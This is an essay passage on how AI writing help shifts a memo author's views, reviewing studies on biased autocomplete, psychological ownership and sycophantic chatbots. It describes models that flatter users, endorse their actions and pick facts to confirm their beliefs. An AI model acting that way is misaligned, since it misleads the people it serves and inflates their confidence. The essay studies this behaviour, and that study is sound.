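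Festinger's original idea did not depend on choice, so it could still be right despite this result. Students who argued for higher fees reported more discomfort and inner conflict than those who wrote the neutral essay. But among students who had chosen to argue for higher fees, those who felt worse were less favourable to them afterwards, and Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that discomfort produced the change in attitude. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since they hadn't designed the study to examine feelings.

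Critics have defended the role of choice. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2024) pointed out that 4.4 out of 9 is close to the middle of the scale, so students in the "no choice" group may have changed their minds because they felt fairly free. Pauer, Linne and Erb reanalysed the data in *From the illusion of choice to actual control* (2024), using how free each student reported feeling, regardless of group. Students who argued for the rise moved towards it only if they reported a lot of freedom.

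In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied on behalf of the replication team that the reanalysis is a correlation, which other things could explain. For example, a student who feels strongly about fees may both feel less free while arguing for them and be harder to persuade. Nine earlier studies had reported even higher feelings of freedom in their low-choice groups, and the researchers had still counted the results in favour of the theory. Sleegers and colleagues also looked at about a hundred earlier experiments of this type and found a median of 13.5 people per group and no plans registered in advance.

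On the role of choice, the replication deserves more weight than those small studies, although it tested only one method and its authors agree that it does not refute the whole theory. People who write a memo should probably expect to persuade themselves to some extent, whether they volunteered to write the case or their boss told them to.

Dissonance doesn't explain the director well. The students were arguing against their own opinion, but the director already leaned towards buying and had little conflict to resolve. A simpler explanation covers both. People who have to argue for a position look for reasons to support it, then judge the question by the reasons they found, without allowing for their one-sided search. Someone arguing for what they already believe would be just as prone to this.

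The debating study gives this explanation some support. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters had thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that this imbalance accounted for 14 per cent of the gap in factual beliefs, 44 per cent of the gap in confidence and 58 per cent of the gap in donations. These estimates depend on the debaters' own counts and on statistical assumptions, and leave most of the gap in factual beliefs unexplained. The director's credence is perhaps closest to the debaters' confidence, because both are judgements of how strong a case is.

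If one-sided searching is a large part of the cause, the author can also return to the two reasons for doubt in the record when new reasons for buying accumulate, because the author wrote them down before the search began to favour one side. Both studies, however, had people think up their own arguments, and the effect may differ when a model supplies the words.

### Whether the record itself commits the author

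A sceptic could say that writing the view down causes the problem the record is meant to reveal. After writing "0.60, leaning towards buying", the director may find that view harder to give up, out of pride or a wish to be consistent.

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, asked students to compare the lengths of lines while other people gave wrong answers. Students who had first written down their own judgement gave in to the group less often. Those who wrote on paper gave in less than those who wrote on a child's pad and wiped it clean after each answer. Apparently, writing down a view can make people hold on to it even if nobody else will read the note.

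The more recent studies suggest that this effect need not be large. In the replication by Vaidis and colleagues, the essay had about the same effect on students who had given their opinion on fees in advance as on those who hadn't. But the researchers did not decide at random who answered early, and a tick on an anonymous survey of student issues is easy to forget. The debaters answered the same questions at the start of the tournament and on the second day, and their earlier answers did not stop them from moving towards the side they had argued.

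A director who becomes attached to 0.60 is less likely to drift towards 0.85, but may also give too little weight to real evidence such as the invoices. That is a smaller danger than attachment to the conclusion, and the record's last entry reduces it by committing the director in advance to changing course if running costs are too high.

Publishing the record could make it embarrassing for a director who has told the whole committee "0.60" to come back with 0.35. The director might also choose the number for its effect, writing 0.75 to show conviction or 0.40 to appear in the memo as a sceptic won over by the facts. The record would then be part of the persuasion, and nobody could use it to measure how far the director's view had moved.

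An author can quietly rewrite or lose a private record. An author who wants approval may also be tempted not to write one, feeling that doubts on file can only get in the way. Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their side before the tournament did score slightly higher with the judges, though Schwardmann and colleagues call the evidence only indicative.

The best compromise is to keep the record private during drafting but make it hard to alter. The director can email it as a sealed attachment to a colleague who has no part in the decision and agrees not to open it until the memo is finished. The director then writes down a new credence before looking at the old one, so that the first number doesn't influence the second.

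## While drafting, notice whose ideas are being developed

Once the record is sealed, the director can start on the memo. Unlike the debaters and the students who wrote about fees, the director will mostly read a model's arguments and choose which to keep. The director might become less attached to the case for buying, since the model writes most of the words. The memo might also end up full of ideas that the director would never have had and can't later tell apart from their own. Experiments have found signs of both effects.

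### Essays written with a biased assistant

Much of this research uses autocomplete, which offers to finish a sentence as you type in an email or word-processing program. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set to argue one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that the people given this assistant were twice as likely as unaided writers to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to report the same opinion afterwards.

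Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, followed this with two more experiments, both preregistered, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided. Others wrote with GPT-3.5, which the researchers had programmed to favour testing. It suggested about 24 words at a time, which people could accept by pressing tab. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion in a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

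Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people who wrote with suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Arguing for higher fees without a model moved students by about half a point on a nine-point scale, so the shift with suggestions was roughly twice as large relative to the length of the scale. The topics and people differ too much to attribute the larger shift to the model.

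Reading the list of arguments had a weaker effect than writing with the suggestions. So the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift, and something about seeing them while writing one's own essay seems to matter. The comparison is imperfect because the suggestions kept appearing as people typed, while the list appeared only once. About 30 per cent of the people with the assistant never accepted a word from it, and their opinions shifted too.

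The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked for people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's views shifted. GPT-4's suggestions leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. People who wrote with GPT-4 shifted towards the side it suggested, while those who wrote alone did not change their views.

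Most people who saw the biased suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that telling people about the bias would help, as similar warnings have done with misinformation. They warned some people before the essay and told others straight after it, but neither approach reduced the shift.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the cause. Writers may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had written, or inferred their opinions from their own essays. The suggestions may also have made one side's arguments easier to recall, as one-sided preparation seems to do for debaters.

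### From having ideas to judging them

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an AI assistant that argued for or against it. The researchers replayed each person's session on screen and paused at important moments to ask what the writer had been thinking.

People usually began with their own ideas, such as writing about friends they had made online during the pandemic. But whenever they paused for a second or two to think, a suggestion appeared and they read it. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one of them said. "I'm reading the sentence." They had gone from working out what they thought to deciding whether they agreed, which took less effort.

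Several writers accepted AI-suggested sentences that merely didn't contradict their views. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Writers then added examples from their own lives and changed the wording to sound more like themselves, but they usually kept the underlying idea. Even people who disliked a suggestion sometimes spent their next sentences arguing against it. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing.

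The writers felt in control throughout because they could reject or change anything. One had turned down some of the assistant's suggestions and so was sure it had no influence. But the assistant determined which ideas the writers saw, and therefore which ones they could reject.

Something similar may have happened with the director's paragraph on faster deliveries. The director hadn't thought of deliveries, but the paragraph wasn't wrong. Suppose the director adds a sentence about a customer who complained last November. The paragraph now mentions a real customer and sounds like the director, but nobody has asked whether faster deliveries would bring in any money, which the payback depends on.

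Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, so their analysis explains that result in more detail but doesn't independently confirm it. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or online bullying, had 3.97 times the odds of mentioning it in their essay. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only words that people had written themselves. If one person in five would have raised a topic unprompted, 3.97 times the odds would mean that about half do, and 1.65 times the odds would mean about 29 per cent.

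Writers' own choice of topic probably explains some of this association, because the assistant continued whatever they were writing. Someone already writing about bullying would get more suggestions about bullying. The random assignment gives clearer evidence that the assistant influenced what people wrote about. People given the critical assistant wrote more than unaided writers about addiction and loneliness, while people given the favourable one wrote more about staying connected around the world.

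People took about 31 per cent of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7 per cent sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. They had a suggestion on the screen for nearly two minutes of that time, and probably spent much of those two minutes reading it.

### What carries over to a business memo

The researchers in these experiments deliberately biased their models, so the results show what a one-sided assistant can do but not how often ordinary ones do it. The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old. The essays were short and covered public issues in which most writers had nothing at stake, and nobody checked whether the shift lasted for weeks. The director also uses a chat window, not autocomplete, and can think for ten minutes before asking for anything. Bhat and colleagues warn that the effects may be weaker with tools that interrupt less.

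But the director supplied a bias too, by saying in the opening message that they leaned towards buying and asking for a case to put to the committee. This had much the same effect as the researchers' hidden instructions. Unlike the people in the experiments, the director knows about the bias, but that may not protect them much, since warnings made no difference in the experiments.

Even when nobody has planted a bias, a model can change what people put their names to. In the main study in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their views on political proposals. They then received a second paragraph from ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, based on something they had written or on a rating of how far they agreed, and could edit it until it reflected their opinion. In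 77 per cent of cases they changed nothing. In 63 per cent they preferred the model's paragraph to their own, about half the time because, they said, it expressed their opinion better.

Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which were which. On a 100-point scale, writers seemed 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more politically extreme in the model's versions. Most writers had said they did not want to seem more extreme. In a follow-up study, warning writers about this tendency did not make them edit more or choose their own paragraph more often.

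Röttger and colleagues did not test whether the writers' own opinions moved. But a memo can mislead a committee even if the director's opinion never changes. If the director is 60 per cent sure and approves a memo that sounds 85 per cent sure, the committee overestimates how sure the director is.

### Text that feels like somebody else's

Other experiments suggest that using a model might weaken an author's attachment to the work. They measure psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own, regardless of who legally owns it. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024), 31 people produced very short stories with and without a model. On a scale from 1 to 7, average ownership was 1.80 when they gave the model a prompt of about three words, 3.90 when the prompt was 50 to 100 words, 4.57 when it was about as long as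 the story, and 6.29 when they wrote the whole story themselves. In a second experiment, still longer prompts did not increase ownership further.

Work documents show a similar drop in ownership. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) asked 176 people with degrees to write an email on their own, a project proposal with a model's suggestions, and a job application letter with suggestions from the same model presented as a writing coach. On a seven-point scale, people felt about one point less ownership of the proposal than of the email, and 0.85 points less of the letter. Some of this could be due to the kind of document, since everyone wrote the email alone and the other two with help. The proposal is about the closest thing to a decision memo in this research.

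For half of the participants, Zhang and colleagues gave the model a description of the person's style, based on a sample of their earlier writing. These participants felt 0.43 points more ownership, and took about five percentage points more of their text from the model. Text can therefore feel more like an author's own when the author wrote less of it, so an author can't tell where a paragraph came from by how familiar it sounds.

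The largest of these studies, *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), was about personal goals. All 470 participants wrote a reflection on the past year. About half then wrote three goals for themselves. The rest retyped, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflection.

| | Wrote their own goals | Received the model's goals |
|---|---|---|
| How well structured the goals were (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
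| Ownership (1 to 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment to the goals (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Acted on at least two goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The model's goals were more specific and easier to measure, but people cared less about them. People who received the model's goals also remembered them less accurately, although those goals contained more numbers and deadlines to remember. The last row covers the 332 people who answered a second survey two weeks later, and is based on their own reports of what they had done. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the loss of ownership accounted for most of the gap in commitment and about a third of the gap in action.

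Chi and colleagues use "commitment" to mean the resolve to carry out a goal, not attachment to a conclusion one has argued for. The difference matters for a memo because the director needs to be able to drop the idea of buying while drafting, but will have to find tenants and keep running costs down if the committee approves the purchase. The director may do that work badly if the plan never felt like their own.

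### What this predicts for a director who steers many rounds

A model's text can change people's opinions and still feel less like their own. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier brainstorming experiment in which people's ideas came to reflect their chatbot's values, while their feeling of ownership fell.

A director who accepted the first draft unchanged would resemble the people who received finished goals. They would probably feel little ownership of the memo, remember its details poorly and be fairly willing to discard it. They could still have become more confident that buying was right, because they had just read a page and a half of reasons to buy.

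The director's sense of ownership after four rounds of steering is harder to predict. The requests are mostly short, which suggests low ownership, but length may matter less than effort. In Joshi and Vogel (2026), *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, people again used a model to write stories. In one condition, anyone who submitted a short prompt had to hold down a button for up to a minute. In another, they had to move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The third had no obstacle. Median ownership was about 28 out of 100 with no obstacle, 41 with the button and 47.5 with the slider.

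The obstacles led people to write longer prompts, but their sense of ownership was more closely related to how mentally demanding they found the task than to how many words they wrote. One participant felt a deeper connection to the story after working the slider, "since I sort of had to work for it". Everyone did the version without obstacles first, so practice may have contributed. Moving a slider doesn't improve a story, but if it can make the story feel more like one's own, a director who spends an afternoon asking for changes to a memo could become attached to it whether or not the argument has improved. Effort can't be the whole explanation, because the people who retyped the model's goals still felt the goals weren't really theirs.

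Unlike those people, the director chose the recommendation before the model wrote anything. The director's sense of ownership will most likely grow with each round. It would be strongest for the recommendation and the paragraphs the director has reworked, and weaker for paragraphs the director accepted unchanged. By the fourth round, the director could be almost as committed to buying as if they had written every word, while relying on several reasons they had never thought through and would struggle to defend in the meeting.

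This is an inference from stories, personal goals and short essays. Chi and colleagues did not test repeated revision, and they call its effect on ownership an open question. An experiment could settle it by asking managers how confident they are after each round of revision. If their confidence rose as much after rounds that changed only the prose as after rounds that added facts, the rise would more likely be due to working on the memo than to the evidence.

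### Outline first, then ask for questions

The simplest precaution is for the author to work out the argument before seeing the model's version. Röttger and colleagues gave their models different amounts of the writer's own material. When the model received only a rating of how far the writer agreed with a proposal, its paragraph changed readers' impressions by an average of 10.5 points across 20 qualities. With bullet points, the average change was still 10.2. With a full paragraph from the writer, it fell to 6.0 when the researchers asked the model to improve the paragraph and 4.8 when they asked it to rewrite it. Some of these changes were welcome, such as greater clarity, but the pattern suggests that an outline of a few bullet points leaves the model a lot to fill in.

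A useful outline for the director might be half a page of rough but complete sentences that work through the payback: what the company would save in rent, what the building would cost to run, and what it could earn when the company doesn't need it. The outline should also include the two reasons for doubt from the record. Without them, the memo would reflect the director's one-sided search for arguments instead of the model's. An author who can't finish a sentence such as "The building will cost about ... a year to run" knows what to look up before drafting starts.

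The director can then ask the model for questions instead of a memo. In the first message, the director can describe the building and the current rental arrangement, without mentioning a preference, and ask what someone would need to know to judge whether the purchase would pay for itself within three years. The questions might include who would repair the roof, what the building would fetch if the company sold it, or whether the landlord would accept less rent. The director should answer them from documents and phone calls, because asking the model to answer its own questions would produce another draft.

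Joshi and Vogel tried something like this in a second experiment, where a model offered questions while people wrote their prompts. With the button or the slider, the typical prompt was about 150 words long, roughly 100 more than in the first experiment, and 24 of the 30 participants liked the questions. Participants' sense of ownership did not clearly rise, although a study this small could miss a moderate increase. Chi and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which chatbots guided people through writing their own goals. The goals improved, but people were no more committed to them.

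That result was disappointing for a tool meant to motivate people, but it is encouraging for decision memos because it suggests that a model's guidance can improve what an author writes without making them more attached to it. We don't know whether the same holds for a recommendation the author already favours.

Questions from the AI can still steer the author. "How much faster would deliveries be?" introduces faster delivery as a benefit, just as a finished paragraph would. The director can ask for equal numbers of questions about why the purchase might fail and why it might succeed, then cross out any whose answer would not change the payback estimate.

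Once the director has answers, the model can write, preferably one section at a time and from the director's own sentences. Bhat and colleagues recommend that designers separate help with expressing an idea from help with finding one. An author can do the same in a chat by asking in one request for clearer wording and no new reasons, and in another for a plain list of considerations the outline has missed. An unfamiliar reason is easier to judge in a list than in the middle of a smooth paragraph.

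The director still has to read the result closely. When Röttger and colleagues added a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position, the models' paragraphs still made writers seem more extreme, and the instruction had no clear benefit.

Drafting this way is slower at the start and gives up some of the effort a model saves. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people who wrote proposals and letters with a model's suggestions found the work noticeably less demanding. For a routine purchase like printer paper, that saving may be worth more than the precaution. The outline and the questions are most useful when the decision is expensive and the author already favours one option.

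### Mark which reasons came from the model

Authors are bad at remembering which ideas were theirs. Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people think up solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and then write a sentence about each solution, doing each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, the researchers showed the participants the solutions and asked where each idea and sentence had come from.

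People were worst at identifying the source of an idea when the chatbot had contributed to only the idea or only the wording. Compared with solutions they had produced entirely alone, their odds of being right were 95 per cent lower when the idea came from the chatbot and they wrote the sentence themselves, and 86 per cent lower when the idea was theirs and the chatbot helped with the sentence. If people were right for 95 per cent of their unaided ideas (an invented figure), a 95 per cent drop in the odds would mean they were right only about half the time. People also overestimated how well they had done.

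A director who rewrites the model's paragraph on deliveries is in the worst of these situations, and the committee may well meet a week later. The remedy is to mark each reason when it enters the draft, noting where the idea came from separately from who worded it. After the third round, the director's notes might look like this:

| Reason in the draft | Idea came from | Wording came from |
|---|---|---|
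| Renting overflow space costs too much | Director | Model |
| Total of last year's rental invoices | Company files | Model |
| Faster deliveries | Model | Model, then director |
| Room for growth | Model | Model |

A reason suggested by the model can be as good as one of the director's own. The director might never have thought of deliveries, and a few calls to customers could show that they matter a great deal. The director's own reasons can also contain mistakes. The rent figure in the record came from memory, and the invoices came to more. The marks show which reasons contributed to the director's original confidence of 0.60 and which were added later. The model supplied two of the four reasons, and neither is supported by a figure. If those two explain much of the rise in the director's confidence, the director should look for evidence on them before the fourth round, when the model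 will make them sound more certain.

Nobody has tested whether marking reasons keeps an author's opinion from shifting. General warnings about bias failed, and marks could too. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that people may need a reminder in the moment, next to the biased suggestion. A mark at least makes the author stop at that point, before the new reason starts to feel familiar. The director should also save the whole chat, so that if a mark is missing, someone can check who raised the reason first.

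## When the model fits its help to the author

Several studies have found that authors can become surer of what they already think when a model supplies reasons that suit it. But a large experiment from 2026 found that a sycophantic model brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Both findings are probably right, because the studies gave people different tasks and compared different things.

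### Facts chosen to fit a belief

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out what would happen to someone who reasons perfectly but misunderstands where their evidence comes from. This person is considering several hypotheses and has a credence in each. They tell a chatbot which one they have in mind, and it replies with a fact, d. They then revise their credence in every hypothesis, h, by Bayes' rule, written here with probabilities instead of odds:

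new credence in h = old credence in h × p(d | h) ÷ p(d)

Here p(d | h) is the probability of the fact if h is true. The last term, p(d), is the probability of the fact given everything the person now believes. It is the average of p(d | h) over all the hypotheses, weighted by the person's credence in each.

If the chatbot ignores the person's hypothesis and reports facts as they turn up in the world, each reply makes the person more confident in the hypotheses that predicted the fact well and less confident in the others. After enough replies, the person puts nearly all their confidence in the hypothesis that best predicts the facts, and so approaches the truth.

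In this analysis, a sycophantic chatbot picks the kind of fact one would expect to see if the person's hypothesis were true. The fact may be accurate, but the person mistakenly revises their beliefs as if nobody had selected it.

In an invented example, a hundred directors each have a credence of 0.60 that a warehouse will pay for itself. The analysis assumes that people state a hypothesis with a probability equal to their credence in it, so 60 directors tell the chatbot that the warehouse will pay for itself and 40 say it won't. A typical fact has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the purchase if the warehouse will pay for itself and a 40 per cent chance if it won't. A fact in favour therefore raises a director's credence from 0.60 to 0.69, and a fact against lowers it to 0.50.

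Of the 60 directors who expect the warehouse to pay back, 36 receive a fact in favour, as do 16 of the other 40. These 52 directors end up with a credence of 0.69 and the other 48 with 0.50, so the average is still exactly 0.60. It would be the same whether or not the warehouse will pay back, because the truth played no part in choosing the facts. Each fact turns up exactly as often as p(d) predicts, so its frequency cancels the p(d) in the formula in the average. With unselected facts, the average would have risen to about 0.62 if the warehouse will pay back and fallen to about 0.58 if it won't.

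Each director's experience is quite different from the average, because someone who keeps receiving facts that suit one hypothesis becomes more and more certain of it. The directors learn nothing as a group, but after enough replies about 60 of them are nearly sure that the warehouse will pay back and about 40 are nearly sure that it won't.

Each fact in favour multiplies the odds by 1.5, so only three in a row would raise the director's credence from 0.60 to about 0.84, close to what it was after four rounds of drafting. If the model would have found three such facts even for a bad warehouse, the odds should not have moved.

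### A puzzle about three numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to find the rule behind them. Many people guess something narrow, such as "even numbers going up by two", and test it with another example that fits, such as 8-10-12. The example passes, which feels like confirmation, but it would also pass under many broader rules.

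In the new version the rule was simply that all three numbers are even. The 557 participants each played three rounds with GPT-5.1. In every round they saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The researchers varied how the model chose the next sequence:

| How the model chose | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
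| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| However it liked | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Another version praised people's thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8 per cent of its users found the rule.

The ordinary model in the last row did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often, and their confidence fell sharply as they worked. A sequence such as 14-2-8 shows that a narrow guess is wrong without suggesting another. Sequences chosen to contradict the guess helped less than random ones, perhaps because they could suggest a new mistake. One of the researchers' examples, 2-8-14, rules out "going up by two" but still rises in equal steps.

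The experiment differs greatly from writing a memo. The typical participant finished in under six minutes and had no stake in the answer, and Wason's puzzle is hard because examples that fit the obvious guess are uninformative. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose guesses the model confirmed. But some reasons in the director's draft do resemble 8-10-12. "Room for growth", for example, is true of almost any second warehouse, including one that will lose money.

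### What a perfectly rational user could do about it

The users in that analysis didn't know that the chatbot was selecting facts for them. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether knowing would protect users. They simulated 100-round conversations without human participants. In each round, an ideal Bayesian user voiced an opinion, and the chatbot reported either a random fact or whatever would most strengthen that opinion.

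Some users who trusted the chatbot reached 99 per cent confidence in a false claim. This became more common as the share of sycophantic replies rose, and happened to half of users when every reply was sycophantic. Limiting the chatbot to true facts and warning users that it might be sycophantic each made this rarer, but even together they didn't eliminate it. Warned users were more vulnerable to selectively presented truths than to made-up claims, probably because selection is harder to detect.

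Only an unlucky minority of the warned users were harmed, though. On average, warned users learned to ignore the chatbot if nearly every reply was sycophantic, and so stayed near where they had started. If only some replies were sycophantic, they moved towards the truth.

### Experiments with models that had orders to agree

Several experiments with human participants have found that an agreeable model makes them more certain. In most of the comparisons, the researchers had instructed the model to agree.

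Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested eleven ordinary models, which endorsed people's actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases.

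Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. Those with the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The gap in how right they felt was wider, at 1.5 and 2 points.

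Both models in the live chats were versions of GPT-4o with special instructions, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) quoted in an earlier version of the paper. One had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite. The one-point gap therefore combines the effects of approval and disapproval, and we can't tell how either would compare with no conversation at all. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. The endorsing version was at least realistic, since it endorsed people about as often as leading commercial models do.

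*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) did include an ordinary model. It reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, as described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a model instructed to validate their views, some with one instructed to challenge them, and some with one given no instructions. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats.

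According to Iyer, the validating model made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging model made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. Ordinary GPT-4o had no significant effect on extremity, although the researchers had expected one.

The second experiment extended the design to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, using GPT-5. The third dropped the ordinary model and tested one-sided facts and validation separately, since sycophantic replies usually combine them. One-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain, while validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable. The formal argument would predict this, since selected facts can mislead a careful reasoner and compliments shouldn't. An author who removes the flattery ("Great point!") may still be reading a one-sided selection of facts.

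### An ordinary model that brought people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested an ordinary model on a much wider range of questions. (Schwardmann also led the study of debaters.) They recruited about 1,500 Americans and took 30 decision tasks from an earlier study, so they couldn't pick tasks to suit a particular result. The tasks included estimating a tax bill, forecasting a company's earnings, dividing savings between a bank account and shares, and deciding how much money to give to a stranger.

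Each person did ten tasks, starting each by saying which way they were leaning, for example towards giving little or giving a lot. On some tasks they then decided immediately. On others they first chatted for about three minutes with a model set up to resemble ChatGPT, or with one also instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The suggested opening message to the model included the person's leaning.

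The ChatGPT-like model was clearly sycophantic, raising 63 per cent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Later the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, and about three quarters were less one-sided than the model in the experiment.

Even so, the chats narrowed the differences between people. Without a chat, people leaning in opposite directions made choices that were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat with the ChatGPT-like model, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, and both sides had moved by about the same amount. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from chance. Only one task, about what people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed some sign of a wider gap. Of 249 researchers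 who had read a description of the experiment, 82 per cent predicted that the chats would push people further apart.

On tasks with a right answer, people's accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. They also became more confident in their decisions, both on these tasks and on tasks that depended on personal preference. Rising confidence is therefore not always a bad sign, since it can come with slightly better answers.

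The model instructed to build confidence supported the person's leaning in 77 per cent of its arguments, compared with 62 per cent for the ChatGPT-like model. After chats with the confidence-building model, the gap between the two sides was about the same as with no chat, so the extra sycophancy had cancelled the benefit without widening the gap.

### Whether people allow for flattery

One-sided advice can pull people away from their own side. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that this happens because users expect flattery from a model and allow for it. Employers read letters of reference in a similar way. They know that nearly all such letters are positive, so they take it as a warning when a teacher's warmest praise is that a student was punctual.

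A user can learn from slanted advice by comparing it with the usual slant. Suppose they are used to hearing five arguments for their idea and three against. If they get five and three again, they learn nothing about whether the idea is good, but if they get four and four, they have some reason to think it is worse than their usual ideas. In Conlon and Schwardmann's mathematical version of this reasoning, sycophancy that the user expects does no harm on average. It does harm if a model is more sycophantic than the user is used to, or if the user underestimates how sycophantic models are.

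Two of their findings fit this account. The extra-sycophantic model brought people together less, and people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their original leaning than those who used it less. Supporting and opposing arguments also seemed to have about equal influence, which supports the account. If people had taken every argument at face value, a 63 per cent surplus of supporting ones should have pushed them apart.

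But the researchers didn't measure what participants expected from the model, and frequent users may differ from other people in many ways. People also moved closer together when the model stated more objective facts or, on tasks with a right answer, mentioned a number near it. A user who learns how to calculate a tax bill will improve their estimate whichever way they were leaning, without correcting for flattery. The evidence that models passed on useful information is fairly good, and stronger than the evidence that people corrected for flattery.

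The simulations by Chandra and colleagues are compatible with this account, though they seem much gloomier. Their warned users also did well on average, which is what Conlon and Schwardmann measured. An experiment with three-minute chats would probably not detect a small minority who go badly wrong over a hundred rounds.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
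| Batista and Griffiths | Discover a number rule | Ordinary model or random examples | Fewer people found the rule with the ordinary model, and confidence rose |
| Cheng and colleagues | Discuss a personal conflict | Instructed to endorse or to condemn | People felt more in the right after endorsement |
| Rathje and colleagues | Discuss politics | Instructed to validate, or ordinary, or a chat about pets | Validation made views more extreme; the ordinary model had no clear effect on extremity |
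| Conlon and Schwardmann | Make a decision | ChatGPT-like model or no chat | Opposite sides moved closer, and confidence rose |

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different comparison groups. Only the last two studies compared discussing the topic with an ordinary model to not discussing it at all, and neither found that the model pushed people's views or choices towards an extreme. Batista and Griffiths found that an ordinary model was much worse than random examples, but had no group that worked alone.

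The tasks matter too. In the number puzzle, the player learns almost nothing from a sequence that fits the guess. For a tax estimate, the model can explain the calculation. In a quarrel, it has only one person's account and no way to check it. A memo involves all of these. The model can correct the director's payback arithmetic, but its only information about the rented space, the staff and the landlord is what the director has typed.

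Conlon and Schwardmann also looked mainly at choices, while Rathje and colleagues looked at attitudes. Someone can move to a more moderate position while becoming more certain. For example, a director might decide to buy only if a tenant signs first, and be more confident in this cautious plan than in the original one.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the best guide to quick questions about a decision, because it used many tasks and compared using the model with having no chat. A director who asks an ordinary model for advice will probably benefit a little. The experiment is a weaker guide to the drafting session, because its participants wanted to choose well and sometimes earned money for doing so, while the director asked for a case for buying. The reply to the director was even more one-sided than those from the model instructed to build confidence.

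None of these experiments covers an afternoon of drafting in which each draft builds on the last. Batista and Griffiths used three rounds. Cheng and colleagues' live chats lasted eight rounds, but participants weren't building up a document, and the researchers compared their judgements only at the end. In the simulations, the harm came from a loop in which the user's opinion shaped the reply and the reply shaped the user's next opinion. Drafting has the same loop, but the text is also part of it. The pull towards the middle that people felt after three minutes might persist over four rounds of drafting, or it might fade or reverse.

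### Whether users notice

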